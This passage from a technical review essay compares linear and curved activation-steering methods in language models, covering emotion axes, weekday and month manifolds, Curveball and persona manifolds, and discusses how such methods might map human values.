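In Llama, the emotions' positions on the two axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first principal component alone reached 0.89 for valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. The two Qwen models had similar results, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 for valence and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal. Replacing the models' ratings with human ones left the valence correlations unchanged and raised the arousal correlations to between 0.83 and 0.95.

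These correlations overstate how well the axes would predict new emotions, because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same 27 emotions. Regression on components unrelated to the ratings would still give a correlation of about 0.62 with 10 components and 0.88 with 20.

Sun and colleagues also tested the axes on 44,728 English words that people had rated. The correlation with these ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Isolated words are a hard test of arousal, since "run" could describe a jog or an escape, but the arousal axis still has much weaker support. A fairer test would be to leave out one emotion at a time and predict its position, because this would use the same kind of text.

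### Steering at twelve angles

With two axes, an experimenter can steer in any direction in the plane, including directions between the named emotions. Sun and colleagues tried 12 angles, 30° apart, each at 45 strengths. They used 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as factual questions and the openings of stories, and applied the vector at every layer. A trained model scored the replies for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. The table gives the changes in these scores for the four directions along the axes.

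| Direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (pleasant) | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| 90° (activated) | Negligible | +0.50 |
| 180° (unpleasant) | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| 270° (calm) | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering valence up or down shifted it by almost exactly the same amount, as expected if steering is linear. Arousal did not fit this pattern. Steering towards activation raised it about three times as much as steering towards calm lowered it, even though unsteered replies scored 3.29, well above the bottom of the scale.

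Arousal also rose when the researchers steered valence in either direction. Steering in the pleasant direction raised it about as much as steering in the direction meant for arousal. If arousal depended linearly on position in the plane, the changes at 0° and 180° would cancel, but they average +0.36. Steering valence therefore changed arousal even though the axes were perpendicular, while steering arousal hardly changed valence.

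Sun and colleagues reply that people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. The leak is therefore at least partly correct behaviour if the goal is to resemble humans. The scoring model may also contribute, because it was trained on human ratings with the same tendency. Whatever its cause, the leak limits which combinations steering can produce. Calm contentment requires high valence and low arousal, but steering towards pleasantness raises arousal by more than steering towards calm can lower it.

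The experiment is broader than most tests of steering because it includes intermediate directions and many strengths, and it scores free text. However, the reported changes are averages over the prompts, which can hide inconsistent replies.

### Whether the fitting could produce the circle

The 27 emotion vectors formed a rough ring when the researchers plotted them on the two axes. To measure how round the ring was, the researchers fitted a circle to the points and divided the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. Higher scores mean a rounder ring, and a perfect circle would have an infinite score. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76, each at a single layer.

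These scores are low, since points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8. Qwen3-14B's points are therefore no more ring-like than a disc, and Qwen3-8B's are only slightly more so. Chance could account for some of that difference, because there are only 27 points and the centre was chosen to fit them. Llama's points form a clearer ring, but their distances from its centre still vary by about a quarter of the average distance.

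A larger problem is that the regression can create the ring. It selects axes on which the emotions' positions match the ratings. If the match were perfect, a plot of the vectors would be a plot of the ratings, apart from some stretching along each axis. The plot would then show a ring whenever the model's ratings form one, however its activations are arranged. The actual correlations are 0.97 and 0.87, so the plot is close to a plot of the ratings.

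How freely the regression can fit the ratings also matters. After centring, 27 vectors have up to 26 components, and a regression that used all of them without a penalty could place the emotions in any arrangement, including a square or a spiral. Sun and colleagues point out that their method does not strictly guarantee a circle, because the ratings come from words and the vectors from longer texts. They are right that the regression could have failed, but the more closely it fits the ratings, the less we can learn about the activations from the shape of the plot.

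A permutation test could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would repeatedly shuffle the ratings among the emotions and refit the axes each time with the same number of components and the same penalty. If shuffled ratings gave similar correlations and equally clear rings, the fitting alone could explain the result. The valence axis would very probably pass this test, because the first component follows valence before any fitting, but the arousal axis is less certain to pass.

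Sun and colleagues report that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic independently found a similar circular arrangement of emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. This makes it somewhat less likely that the circle is an accident of one dataset. The evidence would be most convincing if the circle appeared in the leading components themselves, before anyone fits axes to ratings.

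The steering results show that the valence axis controls how pleasant the text is and that the arousal axis has some effect of its own. These findings do not depend on the emotions forming a ring, and would be useful even if the emotions filled the plane evenly.

### What the method would need for values

The same steps could apply to Schwartz's values. An experimenter could compute a vector for each value by contrasting texts that express it with neutral texts, then use regression to find one axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence and another from conservation to openness to change. The experimenter could then steer at the angle of any value, or at an angle between two values.

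Overfitting would be worse for values than for emotions, because there are fewer values. Ten centred vectors have at most nine components, so a regression on all nine could reproduce any order of the values perfectly. Even a regression on three components unrelated to the order would typically give a correlation of 0.58. The experimenter should therefore use few components and compare the result with those obtained after shuffling the value names, as Han and colleagues did for their maps.

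An experimenter who takes the target positions from Schwartz's diagram learns very little from finding a circle, because the diagram already places the values on one. It would be better to ask people or the model to rate each value separately on the two axes, since those ratings might not form a circle. Sun and colleagues' rule of one label per text would also keep any text from counting towards two values.

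Two axes may not be enough, because value vectors may share a component that would likely cause a leak like the one from valence to arousal. The experimenter would need a third axis to measure this component and correct for it. The experimenter would also have to score every reply on all the values, using questions suited to each, to avoid the halo problem in the Big Five study.

A decisive test would fit the axes without some of the values, such as hedonism, which belongs between achievement and stimulation. The hedonism vector should still fall between those two when plotted on the axes, and steering at that angle should make the model write about pleasure. If the model instead writes about a mix of ambition and adventure, the plane reproduces the layout of the diagram but does not represent hedonism.

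## Controlled tasks where the correct geometry is known

Researchers use weekdays, months and numbers to test whether a straight line through activation space passes through the right intermediate states. The right states are known in these domains. For example, Tuesday is halfway from Monday to Wednesday. An experimenter who steers a model halfway between achievement and benevolence has no correct answer to compare the result with.

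### Inferring a mean from samples

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The model's tokenizer has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram that researchers can compare with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two match closely.

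The researchers recorded activations for nine means between 300 and 700, always with a spread of 100. The average activations for each mean lay along a smooth curve. A second set of lists, with a fixed mean and varying spread, gave another curve, and other Llama, LFM and OLMo models showed similar shapes.

Their steering test is essentially CAA. They subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for 700, and added half the difference to activations for 300, which should produce a distribution with a mean of 500 and a spread of 100. The mean reached 500, but the spread became much too large. They then fitted a spline (a smooth curve through a series of points) to the nine averages and moved the activations along it. The mean rose towards 500 and the spread stayed much closer to 100, an improvement they would not have seen if they had measured only the mean.

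Straight-line steering does not have to fail here. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a number k under a normal distribution is −(k − μ)²/(2σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the spread. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives

−[(k − 300)² + (k − 700)²]/(4σ²) = −(k − 500)²/(2σ²) − a constant

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. The researchers steered at the last layer, where the model converts activations into log-probabilities almost linearly, apart from a rescaling step. If the outputs had been exactly normally distributed and there had been no rescaling, the halfway point would have been correct.

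One likely cause of the failure is error in the tails of the model's distributions. The halfway point depends partly on the probability the model assigns to 700 when the mean is 300, four standard deviations away. A histogram can match the true distribution well overall and still be badly wrong that far out. For instance, if the tails fell off exponentially and the spread were still 100 at both ends, the halfway spread would be about 174.

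A wide distribution can also be natural. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's distribution adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model seems to pass through a state of uncertainty between the two means. For a value, this would correspond to wavering between strong concern and indifference, which is different from moderate concern.

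### Reading a curve with local probes

Linear directions can still identify positions along a curve if there are enough of them. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with one direction for each of the nine means. It assigns an activation to the mean whose direction gives the highest score, and its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Similarly, a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, but the angle of the line changes from point to point.

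Together, the nine directions are known as a linear field probe. Neighbouring directions are similar, and the directions for 300 and 400 were enough to estimate the one for 350 without further training. But a classifier trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate the further along the curve it was applied.

The same check would work for a graded value. An experimenter could train a classifier to tell indifference to tradition from mild concern, then apply it to moderate and strong concern. If the classifier failed there, no single direction would measure concern for tradition over the whole range.

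Probes are less reliable for steering than for reading. Moving along the difference between the directions for 700 and 300 again distorted the spread. Following the gradually changing directions preserved it, but only between about 300 and 500.

### Weekdays and months

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following such shapes improves steering. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and fitted two curves:

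1. For the activation curve, they reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and drew a spline through the seven averages in calendar order, closing it into a loop.
2. For the output curve, they took the model's probabilities for the seven days and for any other answer, and averaged them in the same way. They used the square roots of the probabilities, which makes ordinary distances suitable for comparing distributions, and drew another spline.

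The outputs formed a loop too, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to days next to the correct one.

The researchers then measured the distance between each pair of answers along the output curve and correlated it with two distances in activation space, one along the activation curve and one in a straight line. The last two columns of the table show how far the outputs strayed from the output curve during steering, so lower numbers are better.

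| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved steering | Departure, linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Circular order alone does not explain the lower correlations for straight lines. If both curves were perfect, evenly spaced circles, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.99 for weekdays and 0.97 for months. The observed correlation for months is 0.53, so the loop must also bend or have very uneven spacing. A high correlation does not make straight-line steering safe, because the line between opposite points on a perfect circle passes through the centre.

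Steering along the activation curve moved probability smoothly from each day to the next. Linear steering made probability jump between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call teleportation, and near the midpoint it sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day. Across the four tasks, curved steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the output curve than linear steering did.

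Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. The resulting activations lay closer to the curved path than a straight line did. For weekdays, the curved path accounted for 77% of the variation in these activations and 42% of the variation along a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve and that the spline is more than a convenient fit to the averages.

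However, CAA shifts an activation by a fixed amount, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with a point on the path, for both curved and linear steering. Using replacement for both makes the comparison fair, but replacement is practical only when the answer is all that matters. If a model is writing about a family dispute, replacing its activations could erase information about the dispute as well as the weight given to tradition.

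### Two coordinates at once

Controlling two values requires a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk, a long sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The model learned the layout from the sequence alone. The researchers fitted a surface through the average activations for the 25 squares. Moving along one coordinate changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering made the predictions jump between distant squares, as it had with weekdays.

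Sarfati and colleagues show why it matters that the grid experiment used examples from every square. They tried to predict the activations for any combination of mean and spread from two separate curves, one for each. Starting from a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, they added the shift for the new mean to the shift for the new spread, but the predicted positions did not match the real ones. If values behave similarly, an experimenter could fit good curves for achievement and universalism separately and still fail to predict the activations for a model in which both values are strong.

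### What a curve needs before anyone can fit it

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that the spline method requires the experimenter to label every activation with its answer, know the order of the answers, and decide in advance whether the curve closes into a loop, as it does for weekdays but not for ages.

The proposed alternative trains a small network to map activations into a space where distances match the differences between the model's output probabilities. Straight lines in that space become curves when converted back into activations. On the same four tasks, this method reliably reached the target answer. Its outputs along the way were 12 times more natural than those of the other methods for weekdays and 2.4 times more natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

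To compare outputs, the method needs a short list of answer words, such as the days of the week, but not labels for individual questions. Values have no such list, because a model can express benevolence in many ways without using the word.

### Curveball steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) apply curved steering to traits with no natural order, using ordinary two-way labels. Their method, polynomial kernel PCA, describes each activation by its numbers and their squares and products, and keeps the main directions of variation. They subtract one group's average from the other's in this new space and steer along the difference. They then look for an activation whose description roughly matches the result, and add back the part of the original activation that the description left out. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in activation space, with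 a length and direction that depend on the starting point.

In principle, this could make both extremes of a trait more moderate, which no constant shift can do. In the earlier example, moderate texts were at 0 on tradition and extreme ones at −1 and +1. Adding the square as a second coordinate gave a vector that moves a strongly traditional activation from (1, 1) to (1, 0). No activation has those coordinates, because the second must be the square of the first, and the closest one that exists is at about 0.59 on tradition. By the same calculation, −1 moves to about −0.59, and 0 stays where it is.

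Raval and colleagues measured the largest effect that each method could produce in two small models, but they did not test moderation. The first four rows of the table show the percentage-point change in the probability of choosing the target answer, and the other rows show the change in a judge's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
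|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost 5 and tied 1. The abstract calls it consistently better, which overstates the result given its large losses on humour and rudeness in Llama. In Phi, linear steering changed free text by 61 to 90 points but never changed the two-option answers by more than 3, so a poorly chosen layer or range of coefficients may explain part of Curveball's lead there.

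The researchers also generated artificial activations on spheres of different sizes, which let them set the curvature exactly. Linear and curved steering performed about equally when curvature was low, but when it was high, linear steering pushed points far from the sphere's surface. Curved steering therefore helps only if a trait's activations are strongly curved, and the mixed results suggest that this isn't true of some traits.

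### A cleaner straight vector

Linear steering can also fail because the vector contains irrelevant differences between the texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, keep the straight vector but filter it. They start with the difference between the average for the target concept and the average over all concepts. They then look for directions w with a high value of

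(scatter of the target concept along w) − r × (average scatter of the other concepts along w)

Scatter is the average squared distance from the overall mean, and r sets how heavily the method penalises variation in the other concepts. The researchers keep only the part of the vector along the best few directions, often 32.

The test of the filter used training sets in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. Compared with a balanced set, the vector's steering score fell by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction was 0.85 without the filter and 0.07 with it.

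The filtered vector also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of concept. In Qwen3-8B, difference-of-averages steering raised the average Big Five score from 67.7 to 77.2, and the filtered vector raised it to 86.3, almost twice the gain. On a benchmark of varied concepts, the filtered vector scored 75% to 151% higher than the difference of averages. A better straight vector may therefore fix a poor result from CAA, so a poor result alone doesn't show that a trait is curved. Nobody seems to have compared this method directly with Curveball.

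The topic test is especially relevant to values, because the arguments used to build value vectors differ in topic as well as in the values they express. But the filter could also remove part of the structure that researchers want to study. Achievement and power share a motive, so if power is among the other concepts, the filter may remove that motive as noise. An experimenter who wants to preserve the relations between values should filter against topics instead of neighbouring values.

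Like Raval and colleagues, Xenos and colleagues looked for strong effects. They reported the highest trait score that kept the text fluent and relevant, so we can't tell from this whether either method can reliably produce a middle level of the trait.

### Personas and emotions

The closest thing to a curved map of values is a map of whole personas. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, gave three models about 2,000 character descriptions, asked each character 40 questions, and averaged the activations for each character. These averages varied in about 15 to 23 dimensions, far more than the five dimensions of the Big Five. To steer from one persona to another, they linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links, and smoothed it. They added points along this route to the model's activations, which preserves the rest of the activation better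 than replacing it.

Curved steering helped most when the route between two personas was indirect. For the quarter of pairs whose routes strayed furthest from a straight line, the consistency of a persona's replies in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.58 with linear steering and 0.72 with curved steering. The share of steps on which a Big Five score moved in the intended direction was 0.52 with linear steering and 0.69 with curved steering. Random fluctuations would give about 0.5, so linear steering barely did better than chance, and even curved steering moved a trait the wrong way on nearly a third of steps. For the quarter of pairs with the most direct routes, the two methods performed about equally.

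Schwartz's values appear in this study only in some of the character descriptions and in one of six sets of test questions. The surface represents personas, and none of its coordinates stands for a value.

Emotions provide some evidence that straight lines may be enough. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions form a V, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that steering valence in either direction raises arousal. Yet Choi and Weber describe the overall space as almost Euclidean, so straight-line distances represent it fairly well.

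They also tested whether a detour through neutral would keep the text more coherent than steering directly between anger and joy. Three people rated the coherence of 20 sentences per condition from 1 to 10. Steering towards anger scored 2.47 by the direct route and 2.40 by the detour. Steering towards joy scored 8.68 by the direct route and 8.22 by the detour.

I would not read much into this failure. The detour was two fixed vectors, one towards neutral and one away from it. Adding both to the same activation is the same as adding their sum, which is another straight shift. The sentences steered towards anger were also mostly garbled profanity by both routes, so the coefficient was probably far too large for a change of route to help.

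### Fitting a curve to values

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit a curve or surface to a model's activations for human values. The rotation method that Abootorabi and colleagues tested does not follow examples of intermediate values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) computes a contrastive vector for each Schwartz value and adds the vectors for the chosen values to the activations, which is still linear steering.

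Schwartz's theory supplies some of what a spline needs, since it names ten values, gives their order, and predicts that they form a closed loop. But a spline can pass through any ten points in any order, so drawing the loop would not show that the model arranges the values this way. A better test would compare the length of the loop in Schwartz's order with its length in the other 181,439 orders, which a computer could do easily. If the model's values form his circle, his order should give one of the shortest loops.

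Noise is a bigger obstacle for values than for weekdays. Weekday questions follow a template and differ in little besides the days and numbers, while texts about values also differ in topic, style and quality. Errors in the averages can make a straight arrangement look curved. Suppose 11 averages lie in a straight row, one unit apart, and noise moves each by half a unit in an unrelated direction. Neighbouring averages are then about 1.22 units apart, so the path through all 11 is about 12.2 units long, but its ends are still about 10 units apart. Xu and colleagues recommend curved steering when the distance along the surface is more than 1.2 times the straight-line distance, a threshold that noise alone exceeds in this example. In their own data, curved steering helped most where this ratio was high. Noise would not explain that, so at least some of the curvature they found is probably real.

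The lack of correct answers is harder to overcome. Wurgaft and colleagues could compare every step with the model's ordinary answers about weekdays, each a single token. They say that more abstract concepts, such as sycophancy, remain untested, and that their shape may be less visible in the outputs. For one value, an experimenter could fit a curve to texts that people have rated from indifferent to strongly committed, then check whether new ratings of the steered text match the target. For a path between two values, raters would first have to agree on what belongs in the middle.

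Curved steering paths may matter less for preserving relations between values than for reaching intermediate positions. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards sadness with straight vectors also raised anger and lowered happiness, so linear steering can preserve relations between concepts.

Short straight steps may also be enough for intermediate positions, because a straight line between neighbouring values barely leaves the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) does this for temperature and colour, sorting the examples into 5 to 10 bins and moving in a straight line from each bin's average to the next. The same method could move a model from achievement to universalism through hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, using a separate contrast for each step. This would require good examples of every value along the way, but it wouldn't require fitting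 a spline.
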